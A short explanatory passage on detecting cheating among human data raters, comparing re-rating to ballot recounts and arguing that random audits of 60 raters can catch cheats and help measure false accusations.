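Asking the rater to judge the item again is the closest equivalent to reading the ballot, but it is less exact, because the marks on a ballot stay the same while an honest rater may change their answer on a fifth of items or more. One changed label is therefore not evidence of fraud, and the company has to compare the number of labels a rater changed with the number honest raters changed when they repeated the same task.

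Random audits of raters would still be worthwhile, because they can find cheats that every statistical test missed. If 5% of raters cheat, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one cheat. It would also include about 57 honest raters, whose results would help the company learn how often its tests and supervised sessions lead to false accusations.
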